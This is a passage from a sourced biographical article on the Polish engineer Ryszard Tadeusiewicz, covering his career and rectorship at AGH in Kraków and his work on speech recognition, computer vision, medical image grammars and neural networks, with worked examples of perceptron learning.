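# Ryszard Tadeusiewicz: biocybernetics, neural networks and a career at AGH in Kraków

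## Education, posts and rectorship at AGH

Ryszard Tadeusiewicz (born 5 May 1947) is a Polish engineer who has worked since 1971 at AGH, the technical university in Kraków. He was its rector, or elected head, from 1998 to 2005. His research covers speech recognition, computer vision (the automatic processing, analysis and recognition of images), medical images and neural networks, and he wrote widely used Polish textbooks on these subjects. A neural network is a computing system of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections.

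His formal discipline is automatic control, the engineering of systems that measure and correct their own output without a human operator. Many of his posts, though, have had "biocybernetics" in their names. Biocybernetics is the study of control and information processing in living things, and the use of the results in machines and medicine.

AGH stands for Akademia Górniczo-Hutnicza, the Academy of Mining and Metallurgy. It opened as a mining academy on 20 October 1919, and the head of state, Józef Piłsudski, attended the opening, according to AGH's list of distinguished visitors (2021). By the time Tadeusiewicz became rector, it also taught mathematics, physics and computing.

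Most of the biographical record comes from AGH or from Tadeusiewicz himself. The fullest account, which AGH (2022) published in its bulletin, is a tribute by Hieronim Sieński of the university's main library. Sieński drew partly on speeches from honorary-degree ceremonies and refers readers to Tadeusiewicz's own web page for more. The documents sometimes disagree, mostly by a year or less.

### Training and degrees

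Tadeusiewicz comes from Środa Śląska in Lower Silesia. His family moved to Myślenice, south of Kraków, in 1960. He won first place in the national astronomy olympiad before finishing secondary school there in 1965. Physics was his favourite subject, but he wanted to be an engineer and enrolled at AGH's Faculty of Mining and Metallurgical Electrical Engineering. The course included a compulsory half-year as a worker at the Lenin Steelworks, where he won a prize for inventions.

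He graduated with distinction in electrical engineering on 2 April 1971, with a thesis on an "electronic dog" that recognised speech. The day before, he had started as a trainee at AGH in Henryk Górecki's institute, where, according to Sieński, every student dreamed of working.

Polish academic careers involve degrees and posts without exact English counterparts. The degrees are the magister (master's), the doctorate and the habilitation, a degree above the doctorate that is traditionally required for a professorship. The posts, in ascending order, are assistant, adiunkt (roughly an assistant professor), docent (a senior post below professor), associate professor and full professor. The title of professor is separate from any post and stays with the person. Universities cannot confer it, and a central state commission decides who receives it, as AGH's *Curriculum Vitae Professor Ryszard Tadeusiewicz*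 explains for readers abroad.

Tadeusiewicz received his doctorate on 29 April 1975 for a thesis on selected problems in recognising sound patterns. Antoni Pach supervised the thesis, which earned another distinction. His habilitation thesis was titled *Głosowa łączność człowieka z maszyną cyfrową* ("Voice communication between a human and a digital machine"), and one reviewer proposed ranking it in the best tenth of Polish dissertations. Both theses were part of his early work on machine speech recognition.

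Sources date Tadeusiewicz's habilitation to either 1980 or 1981. An official curriculum vitae from his last term as rector, *prof. zw. dr hab. inż. Ryszard Tadeusiewicz*, gives both: 28 April 1980 in the list of degrees at the top, and 1981 in the prose a page later. The year 1981 also appears in AGH's 1999 notice of his re-election and in the English curriculum vitae, but the sentence is practically the same in all three, so they are hardly independent sources. AGH's Ukrainian-language summary, *Ришард Тадеусєвіч*, repeats the exact date of 28 April 1980. Sieński's biography gives the year as 1980, as does *Profesor dr hab. inż. Ryszard Tadeusiewicz*, a leaflet that the University of Zielona Góra issued for his honorary doctorate there in 2005.

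So 1980 is very probably right. The other year may come from his promotion to docent on 1 March 1981. The exact dates are still somewhat uncertain, since the same official list has him as an adiunkt "with habilitation" from 1 February 1980, almost three months before the degree.

He also studied medicine at the Medical Academy in Kraków but did not finish. Only Sieński says this plainly; the curricula vitae mention the studies but not their outcome. They also differ on when he studied medicine. The English version puts it after his master's degree, and the Zielona Góra leaflet after his doctorate of 1975. The official curriculum vitae places it "after obtaining an academic degree in automatic control". In Polish usage, an academic degree (*stopień naukowy*) means a doctorate or a habilitation, while a master's is only a professional title. That favours the later date, and the English version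 looks like a loose translation. He also studied mathematical and computing methods in economics, which proved useful in his second job, at Kraków's Academy of Economics.

### Posts at AGH

The dates in this table come from the official curriculum vitae and, for the years after it, from Sieński's biography.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1971–1975 | Assistant, then senior assistant (from 1973) |
| 1974–1982 | Head of the Independent Laboratory of Biocybernetics (acting head until 1979) |
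| 1975–1981 | Adiunkt |
| 1980–1988 | Deputy director of the Institute of Automatic Control, Systems Engineering and Telecommunications |
| 1980–1992 | Head of the institute's biocybernetics division |
| 1981–1986 | Docent |
| 1986 | Title of professor and post of associate professor (1 February) |
| 1991 | Full professor (1 October) |
| 1996–1998 | Vice-rector for research |
| 1997–2012 | Head of the Department of Automatic Control |
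| 1998–2005 | Rector |
| 2012–2016 | Head of the Department of Automatic Control and Biomedical Engineering |

The official curriculum vitae and the Ukrainian summary both give 30 September 1988 as the end of his deputy directorship, and Sieński gives the same year. AGH's 2004 list of his affiliations, *Institutions, Organisations and Scientific Societies in Poland and Abroad*, gives 1982, which is probably a mistake.

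Tadeusiewicz became acting head of the biocybernetics laboratory in October 1974, when he was 27 and nearly seven months away from receiving his doctorate. He then ran one biocybernetics unit or another without a break until the end of 1992. In October 1997, while vice-rector, he took over a department and also headed its biocybernetics laboratory. He became rector less than four months later and kept the department throughout his time as rector. The department added "biomedical engineering" to its name in 2012, and he remained head for another four years.

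Sieński writes that Tadeusiewicz received the professorial title at the age of 39 and was then the youngest titular professor in Poland. Tadeusiewicz was in fact 38 when he received it on 1 February 1986, three months before his 39th birthday. The claim that he was the youngest is harder to judge, because Sieński doesn't compare him with anyone else. The corrected age makes the claim slightly more plausible but does not prove it.

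Alongside his work at AGH, he taught at most of Kraków's other universities. He taught at the Academy of Economics for thirty years from 1980, and for shorter periods at the Jagiellonian University and its medical college, the Pedagogical University, the Academy of Physical Education and the Academy of Fine Arts. At the Pedagogical University he introduced training for computing teachers, whom Polish schools badly lacked in the 1980s.

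Tadeusiewicz's economics teaching led to work in banking. He had run popular master's seminars on banking computer systems. In 1994 the board of Bank Przemysłowo-Handlowy, a large commercial bank, appointed him adviser to its president, a post he held until 1997. He was one of the main reviewers of the integrated system that the bank introduced in 1995 at its headquarters and more than a hundred branches.

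By 2022 he had supervised 75 completed doctorates. Earlier counts are consistent with that number, with 33 in the AGH election notice of 1999 and 58 in the Ukrainian summary, which dates from 2008 or soon after. The official curriculum vitae also lists theses with names and dates. L. Kot was the first to finish, in December 1981, with a study of how well a computer could recognise simple elements of Polish speech from their frequency bands. Sixteen more students had finished by the end of 1987.

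Tadeusiewicz supervised 75 doctorates on a wide range of subjects and provided the computing expertise for people from many fields. J. Moczko analysed recordings of fetal heart rate (1982), A. Ligęza wrote on automatic planning by backward reasoning (1983), Z. Bubliński used image analysis to supervise the drawing of glass (1993), and K. Wójcik worked on image processing for steering an astronomical telescope (1995). Four of his doctoral students took their degrees in economics.

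### Rector, 1998–2005

Tadeusiewicz became vice-rector for research on 1 September 1996 under Mirosław Handke, a chemist who had been rector since 1993. Handke did not complete his second term because he became education minister in Jerzy Buzek's government, taking office on 31 October 1997, according to the Catholic weekly Gość Niedzielny. He handed over the rectorship on 21 January 1998, Sieński writes in his Biuletyn AGH portrait *Poczet rektorów Mirosław Handke Rektor w latach 1993–1998*. Tadeusiewicz won the election that January and served the rest of the term, until 1999.

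He was re-elected twice. On 21 April 1999 a college of electors chose him for 1999–2002, and in May 2002 he won the term that ended on 31 August 2005. The official curriculum vitae describes his majority as "considerable" in 1998 and "absolutely overwhelming" in 1999, but gives no vote counts. It also calls his third term lawful, in brackets and with an exclamation mark, presumably because somebody had raised the matter of term limits. The answer was presumably that his first term had only completed Handke's.

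Sieński gives the length of the rectorship as "7 years, 7 months and four days", but 21 January 1998 to 31 August 2005 is seven years, seven months and ten days, or eleven if both the first and last days count. The error is small, and it remains true that no earlier rector had served AGH for so long. Sieński adds that this has since changed, because rectors now serve four-year terms, and two of those last longer than Tadeusiewicz's three did. The claim that he was the longest continuously serving rector in Poland first appears in his curriculum vitae, as a forecast made before his last term ended. Sieński repeats it as fact, but neither text compares him with any named rector elsewhere, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

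Tadeusiewicz chaired the Conference of Rectors of Polish Technical Universities from 1 September 1999 to 31 August 2002 and was then its deputy chairman until 2005. Handke had chaired it before him, so AGH's influence among the technical universities may have helped Tadeusiewicz get the post, along with his own qualities. While chairman, he also sat on the presidium of the general conference of Polish academic rectors, which Handke had helped to found.

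AGH awarded Pope John Paul II an honorary doctorate in 2000, which Sieński credits to Tadeusiewicz's efforts. Tadeusiewicz prepared the laudation, the formal speech of praise, and went with the AGH delegation to the Vatican for the ceremony on 3 April. The Pope had visited the university on 17 June 1999 to meet staff and students in front of the main building. There he blessed the restored figure of St Barbara, the patron saint of miners. Returning the figure to the roof that year was another of the rector's projects.

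AGH had 26,510 students at the end of 2000, midway through Tadeusiewicz's rectorship, according to the leadership's annual report, *Sprawozdanie władz uczelni z działalności w roku akademickim 2000/2001* (Tadeusiewicz, Barchański and colleagues, 2001). That was 2,800 more than a year earlier, a rise of about 12 per cent, and the leadership expected some 29,000 in the following academic year. There were 15,805 full-time students, 10,099 part-time students and 606 doctoral students. The leadership took the growth as a sign that AGH's courses suited applicants and employers, which may be so, but enrolment was rising all over Poland in those years, and a technical university in a large city would have grown under most rectors.

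That year AGH also opened a degree course in environmental protection and sixteen new specialisations, some close to its traditional fields, such as welding and metal recycling, and others further from them, such as biomaterials and mathematics for finance and insurance. On 30 May 2001 the Senate, the university's governing assembly, turned the Institute of Social Sciences into a full faculty, which was to admit its first students in 2002/03. The leadership called this the most important development of the year.

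Handke had already said, when he opened the academic year 1996/97, that technological faculties should remain the majority at AGH, with the exact, natural, economic and social sciences alongside them. On this point Tadeusiewicz carried through a programme he had helped to run as vice-rector.

For entry in 2001/02, the Senate made a single standard test the basic criterion for admission to full-time study throughout the university. At most faculties the test was in mathematics. AGH also signed agreements with 45 more secondary schools, allowing their pupils to take one examination that served as both the school-leaving and the AGH entrance examination.

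AGH gave the Faculty of Applied Mathematics its own premises, renovated several student residences, and began preparing for a large teaching and conference centre. It also bought land close to the existing campus and not separated from it by a river. This purchase nearly doubled the area AGH owned and probably mattered more in the long run.

Tadeusiewicz inherited sound finances. Biuletyn AGH credits Handke with bringing the university out of a deep deficit, the first such recovery at a Polish university, through a financial system that was still in place almost unaltered in 2022. Around the turn of 2000 and 2001, the state cut its spending on higher education. In his preface to the annual report, Tadeusiewicz calls the cuts "dramatic". He writes that AGH had no clear warning before the end of the budget year, so it began to save too late and many faculties went into temporary deficit through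 no fault of their own. The university still closed 2000 with a surplus, but a much smaller one than in earlier years, and it had to scale back investment and modernisation.

This is Tadeusiewicz's own account of his late reaction as rector, and he blames only the government. A critic could ask why the faculties had so little in reserve. He is candid about other shortcomings, though. He wanted more of AGH's research to reach industry, more patents, more European Union grants and more students from abroad, of whom AGH had 51. He also mentions in passing that the Senate often argued over how to divide the interest the bursar earned on the university's reserves. AGH did come first among Polish technical universities in the 2001 ranking by the weekly *Wprost*, though he grants that press rankings are a matter of convention.

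Growth continued after he left office and accelerated, at least in full-time places. AGH admitted 4,598 first-year full-time students for 2005/06, the year that began just after his last term ended, and about 6,200 for 2007/08, 35 per cent more. His successors called this increase a huge success in AGH's annual report for 2006/07.

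## Speech recognition, computer vision and medical images

### Speech

Tadeusiewicz was trying to make computers recognise spoken Polish long before he ran a university. He wrote the "electronic dog" thesis jointly with S. Kluz, and by 1973 he was publishing on models of human hearing, according to AGH's *List of Scientific Articles and Papers* (2025). He later wrote in a textbook, *Problemy biocybernetyki* (Tadeusiewicz, 1994), that a working model of the ear can make automatic speech recognition easier. In 1975 he published a converter, KART 1, that fed sound directly into a computer. He also applied the methods to industrial noise, for instance to judge how full a ball mill (a rotating drum that grinds ore) was.

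Tadeusiewicz brought this work together in the textbook *Sygnał mowy* ("The Speech Signal", 1988). He divided speech recognition into seven levels, from the raw sound up to the meaning of a sentence. The systems of the time covered at most the lowest four, up to the identification of single speech sounds.

Raw speech amounts to hundreds of thousands of bits a second, more than the computers available in Poland could handle. Tadeusiewicz therefore recommended shrinking the signal with analogue electronics before it reached the computer. A bank of nearly a hundred filters splits the sound into frequency bands, from 100 hertz to somewhere above 10,000. A converter then measures the strength of each band a hundred times a second, on a scale of 32 levels. This reduces the signal to roughly 50,000 bits a second. The information the filters discard cannot be recovered, so the designer has to be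 fairly sure that recognition will not need it.

The computer calculates five numbers from each of these snapshots. Three are formants, the frequencies at which the speaker's mouth and throat resonate. The first two formants are enough to tell the Polish vowels apart. The other two numbers are spectral moments, roughly the centre of gravity and spread of the sound's energy, and they help with hissing consonants such as *s*. The computer has to finish within 10 milliseconds, before the next snapshot arrives.

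Tadeusiewicz judged a set of features by dividing the smallest distance between two classes of sounds by the largest spread within any one class. A result above 1 was satisfactory, but he admitted that one usually had to settle for less.

The next step is segmentation, which divides continuous speech into units. Whole words are easy to separate, but Polish is heavily inflected, and Tadeusiewicz estimated that a full recogniser would have to store at least 500,000 word forms. Polish has only about 40 phonemes, or basic sounds, but they run into one another, so a program cannot easily find the boundaries. He avoided this problem by treating every 10-millisecond snapshot as a separate unit, a "microphoneme".

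Andrzej Izworski, of the AGH biocybernetics laboratory, worked out which microphonemes were needed for Polish. He took more than 30,000 snapshots of one man's voice, recorded in an echo-free chamber, and had a program merge similar ones step by step. After about 19 hours on a Cyber 72 computer, the program had merged them into 270 groups. Izworski set aside 203 of these as small clusters of noise and oddities. Of the other 67, 52 corresponded to speech sounds and 15 to transitions between sounds. Every vowel had its own groups, but the plosives (such as *p*, *b*, *t* and *d*) all fell into one. Tadeusiewicz called the idea a "trick" to use until somebody found a fast and reliable way to segment speech.

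The recogniser then has to decide which microphoneme a new snapshot belongs to. It can compare the snapshot's five numbers with those of every stored sample and take the label of the nearest one. This is accurate but slow, and it uses a lot of memory. The alternative that Tadeusiewicz favoured is to compute a score for each class *i*:

g(i) = w₀(i) + w₁(i)x₁ + w₂(i)x₂ + … + w₅(i)x₅

Here the x's are the five features and the w's are weights that the program learns from labelled samples. The program chooses the class with the highest score. If it wrongly chooses class *j* for a sample of class *i*, it adds the sample's features to the weights of *i* and subtracts them from the weights of *j*. If it chooses correctly, the weights stay the same. This is essentially the learning rule of the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine of 1958. It works perfectly only if flat boundaries can separate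 the classes, but it needs very little storage, with 402 numbers for 67 classes compared with about 150,000 for all of Izworski's snapshots.

The last step is to turn a string of sounds into a word. The pace of a word varies each time it is spoken, and a speaker may stretch one sound while shortening another. Tadeusiewicz explained how dynamic programming handles this with an example that follows work by Stefan Grocholewski. In the example, the recognized string is *ossaa* and the stored template is *oossa*, both versions of *osa* ("wasp"). Comparing them position by position gives only three matches out of five, so the program assigns a penalty to every possible pairing of sounds: 1 for the same sound, 2 for two different vowels and 3 for a vowel with a consonant.

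| Template (down), heard word (across) | o | s | s | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | **1** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| o | **1** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| s | 3 | **1** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| s | 3 | 1 | **1** | 3 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 3 | 3 | **1** | **1** |

It then looks for the path from the top left corner to the bottom right whose cells add up to the lowest total, moving only right, down or diagonally. There are 321 such paths. The program does not have to try them all, because the lowest total from any cell is that cell's value plus the lowest total from any of the three cells that can follow it. Here the best path, in bold, adds up to 6, and every pairing on it is a match. The program repeats this for each template in its dictionary and picks the word with the lowest total.

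Tadeusiewicz gives a score of "over 90%" for methods that apply this alignment directly to the sound signal. The figure seems to describe the field in general, not a machine at AGH. He states neither the vocabulary nor the number of speakers, which makes the score hard to interpret, since ten words from one speaker are far easier to recognize than a thousand words from strangers. He warns in the same chapter that researchers made so many arbitrary choices that their results were difficult to compare.

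Tadeusiewicz suspected that segmentation might become unnecessary once memory and computing power were cheap, because people do not seem to cut speech into pieces to understand it. His guess has held up, since modern recognisers learn from whole recordings without anyone marking the boundaries between sounds.

### CESARO and the robot's eye

Tadeusiewicz moved from sound to images in the 1970s, this time with plenty of money. KGHM, the Polish copper company, funded the work to automate ore enrichment, including flotation, at a time when the state gave priority to mining research. Tadeusiewicz (2007), in *Rozwój techniki komputerowego przetwarzania obrazów*, a history of his department's work on images, describes the funds as practically unlimited.

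Two of the group's papers from 1979 deal with measuring grains of copper ore by camera, one with their sizes and the other with their shapes. Such measurements would help with flotation, which separates the copper minerals from the worthless rock that makes up most of the ore. A plant grinds the ore to powder, mixes it with water and adds chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water. It then blows air through the mixture. The mineral grains stick to the bubbles and rise in a froth, which the operators skim off, while the waste stays behind. The result depends a good deal on the grinding, because grains that are too coarse or too fine float badly.

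The system was called CESARO, a Polish abbreviation for "digital experimental system of image analysis and recognition". Its builders first had to get a picture into the computer, at a time when computers took their input from punched cards and paper tape. A European television camera sends 25 pictures a second and completes a line every 64 microseconds. At 256 points to the line, for example, a new point arrives about every fifth of a microsecond, too fast for any computer at AGH to read and store. So the team built two devices by hand. A converter turned the camera's varying voltage into numbers, and a buffer memory stored the numbers as they arrived so that the computer could read them more slowly.

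Getting a picture out of the computer was nearly as awkward as getting one in, because the screens and printers of the day handled only letters and digits. To view images, the team connected a television studio monitor through another converter. To print them, they had the printer strike several characters on top of one another, chosen so that the total ink gave the right shade of grey. No scientific printout has survived, so Tadeusiewicz illustrates the method with a well-known non-scientific picture and notes that his department did not process images of that kind.

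The team used only Polish components, since Western parts were expensive or unobtainable. To save time, they packed several pixels into one memory cell and processed them in a single operation. By the late 1980s they had also tried the system on the drawing of window glass and on problems in robotics, telecommunications and medicine.

In a tribute for AGH, Sieński dates CESARO to the 1990s and calls it the first Polish system for analysing and recognising images. Tadeusiewicz, in his own history, dates it to the mid-1970s and calls it the second in Poland and one of the first in Europe. His bibliography rules out the 1990s, since it lists a 1978 paper on optical image recognition in mineral processing, three 1979 papers with CESARO in their titles, and another presented in Moscow in 1980. The mid-1970s date probably refers to the start of the work, so 1979 is the safer date for a system with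 a name and results.

The tribute tends to date things late. It also places his pioneering speech research in the early 1980s, although he had earned a doctorate in the subject in 1975. Its "first in Poland" claim may come from a photograph caption in the 2007 history, which calls CESARO the first digital vision system built at AGH, with "at AGH" left out. Tadeusiewicz had no obvious reason to understate his own machine's rank, so "second" is more believable. But he does not name the system that came first, so the ranking is hard to check.

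After about ten years, CESARO was too slow for the tasks the group had in mind, especially in control, where a late result is useless. In the late 1980s the group began CESARO2, which divided the work among several processors. The design borrowed from biocybernetics, since nervous systems also process images in parallel.

The group used CESARO2 experimentally to provide visual feedback for an IRb6, an industrial robot from the Swedish firm ASEA and the Polish institute PIAP. A robot without sight repeats a programmed movement and misses if the part has shifted. With a camera, the vision system can measure where the part is and the controller can correct the arm. Tadeusiewicz's book on vision systems for industrial robots (1992) grew out of this work. The group also used CESARO2 for some of Poland's earliest research on reading printed and handwritten text by computer, which later helped AGH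 process the forms that applicants filled in by hand. A version of the machine is now in the university's museum of the history of technology.

### Automatic image understanding

In the 2000s Tadeusiewicz and his AGH colleague Marek Ogiela turned to medical images, with a more ambitious aim they called automatic image understanding. They wanted methods that work out what an image means, not just which class it belongs to. The title of a paper they published in 2005 describes understanding as "the Next Step" after "Automatic Classification and Pattern Recognition".

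A recogniser assigns each image to a category from a fixed list. For example, one trained on X-rays of healthy and diseased arteries might label a new X-ray "healthy" or "diseased". This works badly when cases differ widely, as diseased organs do. Two narrowed arteries may look very different, yet a physician describes both as a vessel that narrows and then widens again. Ogiela and Tadeusiewicz tried to capture such descriptions with a "picture language", an alphabet of simple shapes and a grammar for combining them. They applied one such language to X-rays of the hand.

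A simplified, invented case shows the principle:

1. The program finds the artery in the X-ray image, traces its centre line and measures its width at each point. The result is a curve of width against distance.
2. It replaces the curve with short straight pieces and writes a letter for each: *h* for level, *d* for falling and *u* for rising. A healthy stretch gives *hhhhhhhh*, and a narrowed one might give *hhddhuuh*.
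3. It applies grammar rules. One rule defines a narrowing as a fall, then a floor, then a rise. Further rules allow a fall to consist of one or more *d*'s, a floor of one or more *h*'s, and a rise of one or more *u*'s.
4. The stretch *ddhuu* fits the definition, so the program reports a narrowing. If each letter also carries its measurements, the program can add where the narrowing lies and how severe it is. A drop in width from 3 to 1.5 millimetres, for instance, is a narrowing of 50 per cent.

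A few rules therefore cover any number of different narrowings, long or short, including ones nobody has seen before. A physician can also follow the steps and see why the program reached its conclusion. But if the program traces the vessel badly in the first step, it applies the grammar to the wrong string of letters.

King-Sun Fu and others had been analysing pictures with grammars since the 1960s and 1970s, so AGH goes too far in crediting Tadeusiewicz with introducing an "entirely new" subject to international research. Ogiela and Tadeusiewicz mainly added the medical use and the claim that the result amounts to understanding. AGH cites two Springer books (2004 and 2008) and more than a hundred papers and conference talks, but these figures measure effort rather than how often the programs were right.

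In the 1980s, Tadeusiewicz met an objection to the idea that machines could "understand" speech. In *Sygnał mowy*, he dismissed it as a quarrel about words and argued that what mattered was whether the machine carried out the spoken command correctly. By that standard, the picture grammars deserve some credit, since they produce a description that a physician can use and that no one stored in advance.

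But in the same book he wrote that dialogue systems built on key words and sentence templates worked very well within the expected scenario and failed completely outside it, because a computer lacks the knowledge of the world that people share. A grammar of artery outlines has the same weakness. It contains only what the physicians and programmers put into it about narrowings, and nothing about blood, patients or unusual anatomy that the rules leave out, so "structured description" would have been a more accurate name.

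Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has since changed the field and Tadeusiewicz's own work. He was one of seven authors of a June 2025 paper on finding liver tumours in CT and MRI scans with an "ensemble", a combination of several networks. Researchers usually train such a network on scans where specialists have already outlined the tumours, until it can mark tumours in new scans without a hand-written alphabet of shapes or set of rules. An August 2024 paper, also with seven authors, is about classifying MRI images of the brain with a neural network combined with thresholding, an older technique that separates regions by brightness.

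Such networks are good at finding the organ or tumour, the step where the grammars were most fragile. But image understanding was supposed to go beyond segmentation and classification, and a physician can follow a grammar but cannot tell from a network's weights why it reached its result. In the bibliography that AGH publishes, none of the 36 entries from the start of 2023 to April 2025 has "grammar", "picture language" or "image understanding" in its title. Tadeusiewicz's part in the new work is hard to judge because most of these medical papers have between five and ten authors, he is usually listed near the end, and one colleague, Paweł Pławiak, appears on nearly all of them.

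### How much he has published

In 2022 AGH counted 124 books that Tadeusiewicz had written or co-written, 1,354 scientific articles and conference papers, and 1,258 popular articles. By 20 April 2025 his bibliography of scientific papers had 1,400 numbered entries. Tadeusiewicz notes there that about a fifth of his papers from 1968 to 1998 are missing because he can no longer trace them.

The true total could therefore be higher, but the list also includes entries that a stricter count would leave out. The first is an introduction to artificial intelligence in an engineers' diary for 2025, although popular articles are supposed to be listed separately. Others include an obituary, a patent, his unpublished doctoral thesis and a talk he gave as a student in 1968. A 1975 paper on diagnosing machinery from its noise appears twice, with the same volume and page numbers.

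The bibliographic databases list far fewer publications. AGH's *Qualifications of the individual for defining area of expertise* (2022), a curriculum vitae from March of that year, reports 244 in Scopus and 228 in Web of Science. The Scopus figure is about 18 per cent of AGH's count for the same year. Much of the gap arises because these databases cover international journals far better than the Polish conference proceedings and university series in which he published for decades. Scopus recorded 1,887 citations of his work, and his h-index was 23 in both databases, meaning that 23 of his publications had at least 23 citations each. These are the numbers to use when comparing him with engineers abroad, though they leave out most of what he wrote for Polish readers.

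## Neural networks and the title of pioneer

The rule that corrected the weights in Tadeusiewicz's speech recogniser is also the simplest way to train a neural network. He dates the start of his own neural network research to the early 1990s, which is puzzling because he had worked with such rules for decades before neural networks became fashionable in Poland.

### How a neuron learns

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. AGH's *Introduction to neural networks*, a page that Adam Gołda wrote in 2005, lists several functions that can turn this sum into an output. The simplest is a threshold:

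y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, otherwise y = 0

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, θ the threshold and y the output. To train the neuron, a teacher supplies the right answer, d, for each example. As in the speech recogniser, the weights change only after a mistake:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(d − y)xᵢ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a neuron should output 1 for a vowel and 0 for a hissing consonant. Its two inputs are the sound's energy at low and at high frequencies. The threshold stays at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the weights start at 0.2 and 0.6. A vowel with inputs 0.8 and 0.3 gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.34, which is below the threshold, so the neuron wrongly outputs 0. Since d − y is 1, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The same vowel now gives 0.705, so the neuron correctly outputs 1.

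It still has to reject a hissing consonant with inputs 0.2 and 0.9, and correcting for one sound can undo the correction for the other:

| Correction | Sound | Sum before | Output | Right answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vowel | 0.34 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.75 |
| 2 | hiss | 0.795 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| 3 | vowel | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.45 |
| 4 | hiss | 0.585 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 and 0 |

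With the last pair of weights, the vowel gives 0.64 and the hiss 0.16, so both answers are right and learning stops. High frequencies no longer affect the neuron's output.

In *Sieci neuronowe, historia badań i podstawowe modele*, a history of the field, the Warsaw mathematician Macukow writes that Rosenblatt found a training method certain to reach a set of weights that gives all the right answers, if one exists. Often no such set exists. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of neurons can do only a narrow range of tasks, and research nearly stopped for about 15 years. Networks with several layers escape this limit, but training them requires a way to correct neurons whose right answers nobody has supplied. Backpropagation does this by calculating the error at the output and passing it back, layer by layer. Paul Werbos worked it out in 1974, according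 to Macukow, but few people saw its importance until 1986.

### From the electronic dog to a textbook

Tadeusiewicz's "electronic dog" of 1971, which a neural network controlled, therefore came at a bad time for the subject. However, the mention of a network dates from 2022 and doesn't specify how many neurons it had or whether it learned anything. The earliest networks, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in the 1940s, could not learn. In his autumn 2024 lecture *Powstanie i rozwój metod sieci neuronowych wpłynęły zasadniczo na rozwój sztucznej inteligencji*, Tadeusiewicz explains that somebody had to calculate the weights and set them by hand. A dog built by a student could well have used such a network, and it would still have been a neural network.

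Tadeusiewicz also worked on machines that learned. In *Ryszard Michalski*, an article about the Polish computer scientist, Tadeusiewicz (2023) mentions in passing that he himself helped build perceptrons for recognising Polish speech, but he gives no date or results. The claim is credible because the recogniser he later described in *Sygnał mowy* used the same kind of weight correction.

In 1976 Tadeusiewicz told Polish readers about the American Rosenblatt's experiments in a fairly long translator's note, which he added to a book on pattern recognition by Soviet scientists. The lecture ironically calls these scientists the "only right" ones in communist Poland.

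In Rosenblatt's machine, a camera captured a picture and sent signals to 256 artificial neurons. The weights were potentiometers, adjustable resistors like the volume knob on a radio, and small electric motors turned them during training. Rosenblatt connected the neurons at random because people then thought the brain was wired that way.

In one experiment, a perceptron learned from a bad teacher, which sometimes gave the wrong answer. In the lecture, Tadeusiewicz plots the perceptron's progress next to that of one with a good teacher, and marks the bad teacher's error rate for comparison. This comparison is useful because a perceptron can make fewer mistakes than its teacher. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they push the weights in different directions and partly cancel out, while the correct answers keep pushing the same way. The perceptron would learn consistent mistakes, because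 they would not cancel out.

Tadeusiewicz kept returning to neural networks in the field's lean years. He recounts some of this history in the preface to *Odkrywanie właściwości sieci neuronowych przy użyciu programów w języku C#* (Tadeusiewicz, Gąciarz and colleagues, 2007), a book of experiments for students. His first publication on modelling parts of the nervous system by computer was probably a 1974 conference paper. In 1979 he explained the perceptron in *Młody Technik*, a popular magazine for young people. A book he published in 1982 contained a model of Hebb's rule, Donald Hebb's account of how connections between nerve cells change with learning, and in 1985 he wrote about "neuron-like networks" for another magazine.

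Tadeusiewicz also supervised T. Wilusz's doctorate on the computer-aided design of neuron-like networks for signal processing. Wilusz completed it on 4 November 1983, according to AGH's *Supervision of Doctoral Theses*.

Neural networks suddenly became popular around 1990, at first under the futuristic name "neurocomputers". In the 2007 preface, Tadeusiewicz writes that specialists in many fields had "discovered" them. He uses quotation marks because a few biocyberneticists had known about the networks' properties for years. He says he was the only such specialist in Poland and had been modelling the brain for at least 20 years. That figure fits if he is counting from the electronic dog, but the 1974 paper appeared less than 20 years before 1990.

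Tadeusiewicz's textbook *Sieci neuronowe* ("Neural Networks") sold out its first printing in two weeks and went into a corrected second edition the same year, as Tadeusiewicz and Szaleniec (2015) recall in *Leksykon sieci neuronowych*. They don't give the size of the printing, so it is hard to judge how well the book sold. By 2015 it had more than 500 citations in Google Scholar, and universities had asked Tadeusiewicz to review over 20 doctoral theses that built on it.

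The book was almost certainly published in 1993. AGH's *Books (monographs, textbooks and university lecture notes) written by prof. Tadeusiewicz* (2024) lists that year with the Warsaw publisher and an ISBN, and the lexicon and the 2023 article give the same year. All three go back to Tadeusiewicz, but he is a reasonable source for the publication details of his own book. Gołda's page has "Kraków 1992", but its year deserves little weight because it also gives the wrong city and misspells the author's name.

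### Turning damaged speech into pictures

Marcin Kapusta's doctoral thesis, *Wykorzystanie sieci Kohonena do wizualizacji mowy patologicznej* (2000), applied neural networks to Tadeusiewicz's old subject, speech. Tadeusiewicz supervised the thesis while he was rector. Kapusta wanted to help doctors judge speech damaged by illness or surgery, such as an operation on the larynx, palate or jaw.

A doctor can easily hear that such speech is abnormal, but it is much harder to judge how abnormal it is or whether it has improved since last month. According to Kapusta, this is because people learn the patterns of normal speech by hearing it all their lives, but have no comparable experience of damaged speech. Every patient also sounds different, partly because each tries to compensate in a different way. Yet the choice of treatment or prosthesis can depend on a simple judgement of better or worse.

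So Kapusta proposed that doctors compare speech by eye instead of by ear. He thought ordinary displays of sound, such as graphs of its frequencies over time, were too detailed for this. Describing speech properly can take a dozen or more numbers at each moment, and he needed to reduce these to a flat picture that a doctor could compare with another picture.

He chose a Kohonen network, named after the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen, which learns without a teacher. Its neurons usually form a grid, and each has as many weights as the input has numbers. For every input, the program finds the "winner", the neuron whose weights are closest to it, and moves those weights closer still:

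new w = old w + η(x − old w)

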